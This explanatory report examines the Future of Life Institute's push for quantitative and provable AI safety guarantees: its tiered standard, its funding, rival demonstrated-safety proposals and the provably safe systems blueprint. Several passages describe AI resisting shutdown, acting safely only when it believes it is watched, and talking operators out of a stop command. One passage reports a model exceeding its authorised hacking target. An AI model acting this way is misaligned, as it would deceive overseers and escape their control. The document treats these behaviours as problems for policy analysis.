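# The Future of Life Institute's campaign for quantitative and provable AI safety guarantees

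## What is the Future of Life Institute asking for, and where did the demand begin?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the researchers Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. It gives grants, runs public campaigns, and lobbies governments in the United States and Europe.

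FLI says AI companies should have to show a regulator that a powerful system is safe before they train or release it. More capable systems would require stronger evidence, starting with outside audits, then a calculated upper limit on the probability of serious harm, and finally a mathematical proof that people will keep control of the system.

*Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets out the full version of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) demand and sorts AI systems into tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. FLI's main argument for the standard is that companies in every other sector, "from automobiles and pharmaceuticals to sandwiches", already have to give satisfactory evidence of safety before they sell to the public.

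### People and money

Volunteers under Krakovna ran FLI in its early days, according to FLI's *About us*. The five founders still make up the whole board. FLI's *Our people* lists Tegmark as founder and chair and Aguirre as president and CEO. In documents from 2023, Tegmark signs as president and Aguirre as executive director.

Elon Musk gave FLI its first large donation, $10 million in 2015, which paid for an early round of academic grants in AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, made a much larger gift, worth about $665 million at the time. In 2022 FLI gave away $372.7 million and lost another $150.8 million on its investments, and its net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million, according to its accounts.

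In 2025, FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that nearly all the year's income, $45.2 million, came from a single related nonprofit, the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI also says it covers its costs from funds "functioning as an endowment", including part of Buterin's gift, so Lightcone probably holds what remains of that money.

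FLI takes no donations from big technology companies, AI developers or governments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. This includes Musk's own AI company. But two of FLI's board members have ties to leading AI developers. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. FLI responds that Tallinn has one vote in five and is under the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. Self-interest is a poor explanation of the demand, because a rule that stopped companies from releasing their best models would also cost an Anthropic investor money. It is still a possible explanation, since costly rules can shield established firms from newcomers.

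FLI successfully lobbied the European Union to cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4 in its AI Act. In October 2023, Tegmark addressed US senators at their AI Insight Forum. In 2026, the governor of Florida directed state agencies to work with FLI on harms from companion chatbots. FLI also publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices.

### Specifications, proofs and bounds

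A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input. If the programmer forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

*Formal verification* means proving, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone thought to test. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). In 2009, a team of computer scientists proved that it met its formal specification.

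Every such proof rests on assumptions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of the guarantee, which is that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can therefore still do harm if the environment does not satisfy φ or if ψ is the wrong requirement. In the paper's example of a wrong requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of picking up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy that goal forever by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so the requirement should have been a clean floor.

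*Bounded risk* is the numerical counterpart. A regulator names a harm H, a period T and a limit ε, and the developer has to justify the claim that

P(H occurs within T) ≤ ε.

An expert's judgement that the chance of disaster is "about 5 per cent" is an estimate, whereas a bound needs an argument that the true probability is no higher than the stated figure. That argument can come from failure records, a model of how accidents unfold, or a proof. A proof links provable guarantees to quantitative ones. If it shows that the assumptions φ imply the safety property ψ, then the probability that the system violates ψ is at most the probability that φ is false, and someone still has to put a number on that second probability.

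According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), quantitative risk modelling of this kind is best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. The Initiative, which convened experts from government, industry and universities to work towards common risk tiers for AI, recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative modelling does not work. Read strictly, FLI's demand would not allow this fallback for the more capable systems.

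Neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI, fit badly into this scheme because nobody writes the program inside them. Engineers choose an architecture, set billions of numerical weights to random values, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on training examples. The scoring rule is the only thing the engineers have stated precisely, and it determines how the network's answers are graded during training, but not what the network will do with inputs unlike the training examples. Nobody has a formula for "stays under human control" that a computer could check the weights against, either.

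Statistical learning theory offers a partial substitute. Its guarantees take this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that has learned from m random examples will err on at most a fraction ε of new ones. In the simplest textbook case, where training picks one candidate from a finite set 𝓗 and the chosen candidate gets every training example right, it is enough that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|𝓗| + ln(1/δ)).

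For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln|𝓗| is about 11 billion. Holding the error rate to one in a hundred then requires roughly 1.1 trillion independent examples, and one in a million requires ten thousand times as many. Theorists have since found much tighter bounds for some networks. A more serious problem is that the examples must come from the same distribution as the cases the system will face in use. A developer cannot promise that for a product open to the public, some of whom are trying to break it.

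### From research wish to regulatory demand

Russell and colleagues drafted their document with input from people who attended FLI's first AI conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It accompanied an open letter that drew more than 8,000 signatures. They divided the work of making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control. They defined verification as "how to prove that a system satisfies certain desired formal properties" and summarized it with the question "Did I build the system right?"

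That was an agenda for researchers, and its wording is mild. It calls verifiability "desirable", "when possible", for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Their optimism came from seL4 and from a programme to build high-assurance software at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They also hoped designers would assemble AI systems from separate modules (one to predict, one to choose actions, and so on), so that guarantees about the parts would combine into a guarantee about the whole. But the core of a modern language model is one large trained network.

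The document, which Tegmark signed, also raises several of the objections made today by people who argue that provable AI safety is out of reach. It notes that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, and that nobody can verify the specification itself because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against. It says that statistical bounds for learning systems held mostly in unrealistic settings and needed prohibitively many samples. It also describes a problem for systems that rewrite themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system powerful enough for the job cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor of similar power is sound.

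The next step was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 principles from its conference at Asilomar, California. The sixth principle is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their lifetime, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Summaries often shorten this to "verifiably safe", which omits the qualification that lets a developer who finds verification infeasible skip it and still comply. The tenth principle goes a little further for highly autonomous systems, which designers should build so that people can be assured their goals and behaviour align with human values. Neither principle specifies a regulator, a threshold or a penalty.

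In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and thousands of co-signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), they asked laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would ensure any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

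The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where it sets a very high standard of proof and deliberately attaches no number to it. A footnote in the letter weakens that standard by citing as legal precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". A product can meet that requirement while leaving plenty of reasonable doubt about its safety. A less famous sentence in the letter is closer to FLI's later standard. It says that confidence in a system's safety must be "well justified and increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Two years later, FLI drew up tiers that follow the same logic.

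No laboratory paused after the letter. Three weeks after its release, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gave legislators seven detailed and fairly conventional recommendations, including independent audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. Under the proposals, an auditor should certify a system only if the developer "can demonstrate that appropriate measures have been taken to mitigate risk". The developer may leave "residual risks deemed tolerable" as long as it discloses them and follows set procedures to minimise harm. FLI asked for neither a numerical bound nor a proof, and it did not name formal verification among the areas of safety research it wanted publicly funded. It did, however, apply the courtroom standard in one case, asking that professionals such as financial advisers prove "beyond a reasonable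 doubt" that an AI system they rely on will comply with their duties to clients.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published in May, called for licensing regimes that put "the burden of proving suitability for deployment" on developers, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines. In September, *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), by FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, took the same position, calling for audits before deployment, a ban on releasing any system that fails one, and licences for large training runs. Tegmark and Aguirre signed the covering letter.

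FLI seems to have first included quantitative risk bounds in its official texts in autumn 2023. That November, its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Framework* (2023) compared rival proposals for AI rules, including FLI's own. One column shows whether a proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a separate column is labelled "Quantitative risk bounds?" Two months earlier, Tegmark had published a paper with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro arguing that mathematical proof is the only route to controllable AI of human-level generality.

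### The allies, and who speaks for FLI

Omohundro is one of four researchers outside FLI's board who have supplied much of the demand's technical content. He had argued earlier that an AI system pursuing almost any goal will tend to resist being switched off, which is one reason to want proof in advance that it can be controlled.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has been involved longest. He co-wrote the 2015 document, and he and Yoshua Bengio advised the FLI staff who wrote the pause letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has the standing of someone who helped invent the technology.

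David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI with quantitative safety guarantees, at ARIA, the British state's agency for high-risk research. In the programme's founding thesis, ARIA proposed starting with a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, rather than with a general-purpose chatbot.

All four co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with Tegmark and a dozen others. It defines a family of methods with three parts: a formal specification of safety, a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification within that model.

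These papers are scholarship under their authors' own names, and FLI is not bound by them. Nor is it bound by much of what Tegmark tells journalists. He was promoting his own research on the odds of losing control when he said of companies building superintelligence, "They have to calculate the percentage", as reported in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. By contrast, he gave the senators his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) as FLI's president. The distinction between personal and FLI work is sometimes unclear, since FLI lists Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* among its own projects.

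FLI staff wrote the pause letter, and most signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign, so a signature is not evidence of support for numerical bounds. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures, does not mention such bounds. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Scientists might reach that consensus through audits, a bound or a proof, and the statement does not specify which.

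## How do qualitative, quantitative and formal guarantees differ as rules?

Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, FLI's February 2025 standard specifies what kind of evidence a developer must provide. The kind required depends on the system's tier, which a regulator determines by counting how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) the system has to a high degree. FLI takes these properties from the initials of AGI, which it reads as "Autonomous General Intelligence" instead of the usual "artificial general intelligence".

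*Strong autonomy* means that a system can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not. *Strong generality* means a wide scope of use, including tasks the system wasn't trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, does not. *Strong intelligence* means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 meet this standard, but GPT-4 does not.

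The count determines the risk tier for all but tier 4. AlphaFold scores 1, and so does GPT-3, which was general but not very competent. FLI put o3 in tier 2 for its generality and intelligence. Tier 4 depends only on computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
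| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system and attack it to find faults, with and without access to its internals |
| 2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | Quantitative guarantee: national authorities approve the company's assessment, which bounds the risk of major harm below authorised levels |
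| 3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: national authorities certify the company's formal verification that the system meets required specifications |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

The count measures what a system can do, which is only loosely related to the harm it could cause. In FLI's examples, MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, is strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in tier 2 with o3, so its developer would have to give regulators a bound on major harm. A narrow model with expert knowledge of virology would need only an audit. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published a month after the standard, Aguirre (2025) raises the virology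 case and suggests a higher tier for it.

Timing is also a problem. The tier depends on what the finished system can do, but the duties begin before training, so the developer has to predict the tier. In tiers 2 and 3, the developer does not have to provide the guarantee itself until deployment, and FLI does not say whether internal use counts as deployment. This omission is odd because a system could escape its developer's control well before a product launch.

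### Which tier does a late-2026 agent reach?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, meets FLI's definition of strong autonomy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can operate a computer by itself, including researching online and installing and testing software. In OpenAI's coding tool, it keeps working while it waits for a user's answer. If no answer comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds back on consequential decisions.

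FLI sets no minimum for "many-step". A regulator could borrow one from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, which rates agents by how long their tasks take a human expert. METR warns that it may skip some releases, so the regulator would probably have to run the measurements itself.

Generality is easy to settle because GPT-4 already qualifies as general. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar environments.

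Intelligence is harder. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the most difficult tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best figure of 240. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. A month earlier, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong had reported that frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail in more open-ended ones. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, but matched the professional on only 15.8 per cent of projects.

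A developer that wanted to stay out of tier 3 would cite these results to argue that its agent does not match experts "across a broad range of tasks". This would be a good argument if FLI had not named o3 as an example of strong intelligence. FLI credits o3 with 85 per cent on the original ARC-AGI test, and Astra scored 98.5 per cent. If o3 is strong in intelligence, so is Astra, which is then strong on all three counts and belongs in tier 3. A regulator could read the definition more strictly and keep Astra in tier 2, but would then have to move o3 down to tier 1.

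In tier 3, OpenAI would have to submit a formal verification to the authorities of every country where people can use Astra. At launch it published only test results, so Astra would not be on sale under FLI's rule. On one hacking task, for example, the previous model went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. On a set of computer tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, Astra scored 2.4 per cent, where lower is better. A tier 1 auditor would want to see both figures, but they would not satisfy tier 2 either, since a failure rate on hand-picked tasks is not a bound on major harm in ordinary use.

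### Has anyone crossed the compute cap?

The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is enough compute to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the cap. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend somebody would have passed the cap around the end of that year.

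We can only infer whether any developer has reached the cap, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use in training, and OpenAI gave no figure when it announced Astra. Existing hardware is large enough. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that number as one site's monthly capacity. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site could reach the cap in about two and a half months. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data centre to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 such runs a month a year later, which would be enough to reach the cap in under a week.

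The newsletter Latent Space calls Astra the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's large data-centre project, which makes a run above the cap plausible. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, picked out two other candidates, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model with the code name Spud. The reasoning starts from a common rule of thumb: training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, where the active parameters are the weights the model uses at each step and a token is a fragment of text. With 120 tokens for each of N active parameters,

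6 × N × 120N = 10²⁷, so N ≈ 1.2 × 10¹².

The commenter's informed guess was that these were plausibly the first models large enough to have 1.2 trillion active parameters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, relies first on developers' statements and then on Epoch's estimates. A regulator without the legal power to demand records would also have to rely on such statements and estimates.

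The answer also depends on which computation is counted, and FLI's standard has no rule for this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* counts only the final training run as "training compute". Aguirre would count every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation and the training of any larger model whose outputs the new one learned from. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10²⁶ on a small one that learns from it. The small model is at a fifth of the cap by Epoch's method and over the cap by Aguirre's.

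It has none for the running limit either. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the limit of 10²⁰ equals about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A popular chatbot might well exceed the limit if a regulator adds up all the copies serving its users, and fall far below it if each copy counts separately.

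### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), which also scores rival proposals, adapts the developer Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" into legal rules. It requires audits from level 2, quantitative bounds from level 3 and proof from level 4. A system can qualify for a level through either the harm it could do or the computing power behind it. Level 3, for instance, covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, as well as any system above 10²⁶ FLOP.

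The older triggers have some advantages. A dangerous virology model would reach level 3 even if it were narrow, and a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. But the compute trigger would also apply to many models regardless of what they can do. Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

At 10²⁷ FLOP, the 2023 policy requires a proof, while the 2025 standard imposes a ban. The 2023 policy also assigns certification to a future international agency, with the UN Security Council approving systems until the agency exists, so any permanent member could have vetoed an American company's model. In 2025, FLI assigned certification to national authorities instead. It also dropped "alignment with human values" from the properties that a developer must prove, which makes the specification easier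 to write. The 2025 standard omits the earlier requirements that developers be liable for harm their models contribute to, even after a leak, and that risk figures account for deliberate attacks.

Aguirre keeps the 2025 tiers and caps but makes one large change to tier 3. The developer must provide a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, which guarantees that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, but formal verification is not compulsory. Aguirre defines a guarantee as "a number characterizing the probability of something happening" together with a reason to believe it, and describes provable safety as "a very ambitious program". The essay expresses the personal opinions of Aguirre, FLI's president, who calls them compatible with FLI's position but asks for less than FLI does. A good enough risk analysis could get Astra approved under Aguirre's rule but not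 under FLI's.

Aguirre also extends the definition of autonomy to systems that someone could "easily" make autonomous. Otherwise a developer could sell a passive model and leave customers to add the few lines of code that turn it into an agent. The essay is inconsistent about timing, because its main text would require quantitative guarantees from the most capable systems "before development", but its table requires only an approved plan at that stage.

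Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would pay for any harm those systems cause, even if no one proves fault, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it uses less than a tenth of the compute caps, or that it is guaranteed safe. Aguirre hopes companies will then wait to build AGI until they can make it controllable.

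### Demonstrated safety

A standard of demonstrated safety puts the burden of proof on developers but leaves the kind of evidence open, so it doesn't require a quantitative bound or a formal proof. Of the 17 AI proposals on the Future of Life Institute's 2023 scorecard, seven put the burden on developers, four set quantitative bounds, and only three did both.

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of FLI's later cap, except at a single international laboratory. Between a lower "danger threshold" and that limit, a company could proceed only with affirmative evidence that extinction risk was acceptably low. They criticized voluntary policies under which a company tests for dangerous abilities and keeps going until it finds them, arguing that such policies presume AI is safe until someone proves otherwise.

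They suggested that, as evidence, a company might show that it can stop a model from ever producing certain content, or that breaking the model's safeguards costs an attacker more than $100,000. But they conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If so, their rule would have halted everything above the danger threshold until someone learned how to show it.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure. The regulator lists the risks and sets a tolerable probability for each. The paper's illustrative figures are 1 in 100,000 for loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The developer then submits evidence about the model's behaviour, internals and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

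One of the tests Wasil and colleagues propose is for deception. Testers prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer passes if its tools can identify the deceptive models from their internals alone. When they proposed the test, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which studying a network's internals in detail had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

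They treat formal proof as one kind of evidence among several. They write that governments might require it above some level of capability if researchers first discover how to build powerful systems with such guarantees. FLI's tier 3 does not include this condition.

Their scheme sets numerical thresholds, but nobody knows how to turn the evidence it accepts, such as a red-team report and a safety-culture survey, into a probability of 1 in 100,000. A regulator that applied the thresholds strictly would end up demanding a quantitative guarantee, while a lenient one would be relying on expert judgement expressed as a number.

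*Safety Cases* (2024) explains how AI developers could adopt the structured arguments that six British industries already use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much risk to tolerate and that developers must show they stay within that limit. It predicts that developers will compete to produce the most comprehensive safety case. They might equally copy the least demanding case that a regulator has accepted.

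### The four standards compared

| Standard | Who bears the burden | What evidence counts | What the regulator must be able to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative guarantee | Mainly the authority, which has to find the faults | Audits, red-teaming, expert judgement | The system itself, including its internals | Auditors miss a fault, or the system behaves better under test than in use |
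| Quantitative guarantee | The developer | A risk model and data that justify an upper bound on the probability of harm | The data, the assumptions and the list of ways an accident could happen | The assessment leaves out the accident that happens |
| Formal guarantee | The developer | A machine-checkable proof | The proof, by computer; the specification and assumptions, by human review | The specification omits a harm, the assumptions prove false, or no useful system ever qualifies |
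| Demonstrated safety | The developer | Anything that persuades the regulator, usually in a safety case | The whole argument, including unfamiliar kinds of evidence | The regulator accepts a weak but persuasive case, or has no consistent basis for refusing one |

FLI says companies should have to show their products are safe, but its tier 1 has the authorities do the audit and sets no standard for passing. If the auditors find no problems, the system presumably goes on sale. Under the other three standards, a lack of evidence keeps it off the market. While the science is this immature, what happens when evidence is lacking probably matters more than whether the evidence is a number or a proof.

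A formal guarantee requires the least trust in the developer, at least for the proof itself. Wasil and colleagues point out that a computer can verify an argument too complicated for the developers to understand. Demonstrated safety relies far more on the judgment of officials, who must weigh evidence that may have no precedent and who could treat two similar developers differently. But it can work with whatever evidence exists. A regulator could accept audits and tests this year, and insist on a bound or a proof once researchers know how to supply one.

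### What FLI leaves open

Tier 2 requires the risk of major harm to be "below authorized levels", and the Future of Life Institute gives neither a level nor a unit. The unit matters a great deal. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per model per year, then 30 models running for ten years could together carry a risk of up to

30 × 10 × 1/100,000 = 3 in 1,000.

A limit on the whole industry would require a much stricter limit on each developer. Every country where people can use the system makes its own decision, so each authority could authorise a different level.

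FLI does not define "major harm" either. A self-driving car that matches an expert driver is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so it falls into tier 2. If a single death is a major harm, a large fleet will almost certainly cause one, and no manufacturer could honestly promise that the probability is tiny. If only mass casualties count, the bound would not cover most of the harm people fear from cars.

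In FLI's defence, legislators often leave such details to an agency, and FLI said its 2023 policy would "require more specification". Some of its allies have gone further by leaving the choice of harms and thresholds to governments.

FLI does not say who writes the tier 3 specification, which is perhaps the most consequential omission. It lists topics for the specification, such as cybersecurity and a kill-switch that nobody can remove, and says the proof must show that the system will never resist being turned off. Someone has to translate these English phrases into mathematics. Developers know their systems best but have a strong incentive to choose a specification that is easy to meet. A company could define "controllable" as "halts on receiving a valid stop command" and prove that its system meets that definition, but the proof would not cover a system that talks its operators out of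 sending the command.

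## What would a mathematical proof of AI safety consist of?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), published seventeen months before FLI's standard, is a blueprint for the kind of proof that tier 3 requires. It is designed for the worst case, a machine that is more intelligent than the people checking it and possibly hostile to them. Tests are weak evidence that such a machine is safe, because it may recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. A valid proof would still hold, because no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or "do what is provably impossible".

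Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a computer can check one by reading it through once. Metamath, an established proof system, has a 300-line checker that a person can read in an afternoon. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let an AI that people don't trust write both a program and its proof, and forbid it only from writing the checker.

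They expected AI to make the search manageable too, partly by splitting proofs into pieces. If a prover can find two halves of length n separately, it searches 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ instead of 10³⁰.

In 2023, proponents of provable safety correctly judged that automated theorem proving was in a "pre-revolution stage". Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reports that by November 2025, AI tools' success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which a machine checks the long, mechanical part of an argument and a person checks the short, readable part. Most remaining disputes about provable safety concern the part a person checks, specifically what exactly the theorem should state and whether it describes the real world.

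### From proof-carrying code to locked hardware

*Proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will satisfy a specification. Necula intended it for modest properties, such as a program never treating one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to AGI. AI would discover the algorithm, write the code and prove it correct, while people, with AI's help, would keep control of the specification.

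They expect the finished program to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because they consider the insides of language models too messy to verify. A network would first learn a skill, and AI would then convert what it had learned into code. One way is for an AI to write out its own knowledge as code. They concede that this may require an AI already at human level, which some researchers think would be too late. The other way is for a second AI to do the conversion, with full access to the first one's network.

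A safety proof offers no protection if computers will also run code that lacks one. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore add *provably compliant hardware*, which checks for a valid proof or digital signature before it acts. They call the rules it enforces "provable contracts". Other rules, such as a voting procedure, govern changes to these contracts. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases its cryptographic keys.

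In Tegmark and Omohundro's main example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under their plan, the design software would not produce a virus unless it could prove the virus harmless, the synthesis machine would not make it, and the drone would not fly. Data-centre chips would also block uncertified AI from running. Any one of these safeguards would stop this particular attack. But a factory that sold chips without such controls would undermine much of the plan, so they want a worldwide standard that binds every maker of powerful hardware.

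### Is it the only path?

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its argument on Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the incompleteness theorem), which states that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that, because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful enough AGI may find that way. They add that people need to have the proof itself, because an adversary can manipulate every other kind of evidence.

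For a computer considered on its own, either a proof or a flaw exists. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, and the proof may be too long for anyone to find or store. A system can also be safe even if no one has found the proof. And the theorem applies only to properties written in a formal language, while "safe" still has no formal definition.

Both men later made a weaker claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which they co-wrote, says its approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Tegmark had already hedged in a December 2023 talk also called *Provably Safe AI*. He said AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, then corrected this to "quantitative safety bounds at least".

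### World model, specification and verifier

In the guaranteed safe AI framework, the *world model* predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output, and the *verifier* checks those predictions against the specification. Without a world model, the verifier could check that a medical pump is never commanded to exceed a set dose, but not that the patient comes to no harm.

The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Each part has its own scale, so level 3 for one is not equivalent to level 3 for another.

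| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
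| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
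| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | A proof short enough for people to read |

According to the paper, a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, and FLI's tier 3 presumably starts at 9. Ordinary red-teaming is at a lower level. A high level in one column doesn't make up for a low level in another, since even a flawless proof about a level 1 world model is about a simulator that nobody understands.

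### A worked example: a drug pump

Suppose an AI chooses how much of a drug a hospital pump gives a patient each hour. The specification is that the patient never has more than 100 mg in the body. The world model is that the body clears at least a fifth of the drug every hour. If A is the amount at the start of hour t, u is the dose and k is the fraction cleared, then

Aₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)Aₜ + uₜ, with k ≥ 0.2.

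Engineers put a small program between the AI and the pump to cut any dose above 20 mg down to 20 mg. The proof has two steps. First, the patient starts with no more than 100 mg. Second, if the amount is at most 100 mg in one hour, then it is at most 0.8 × 100 + 20 = 100 mg in the next. The amount therefore never exceeds 100 mg.

The approach is attractive because the proof doesn't depend on the AI. Even a brilliant, broken or malicious AI couldn't push the amount above 100 mg as long as it acts only through the pump. In the paper's terms, the verifier is at level 10 because anyone can read the proof. The specification is at level 3, and so is the world model if doctors have audited it.

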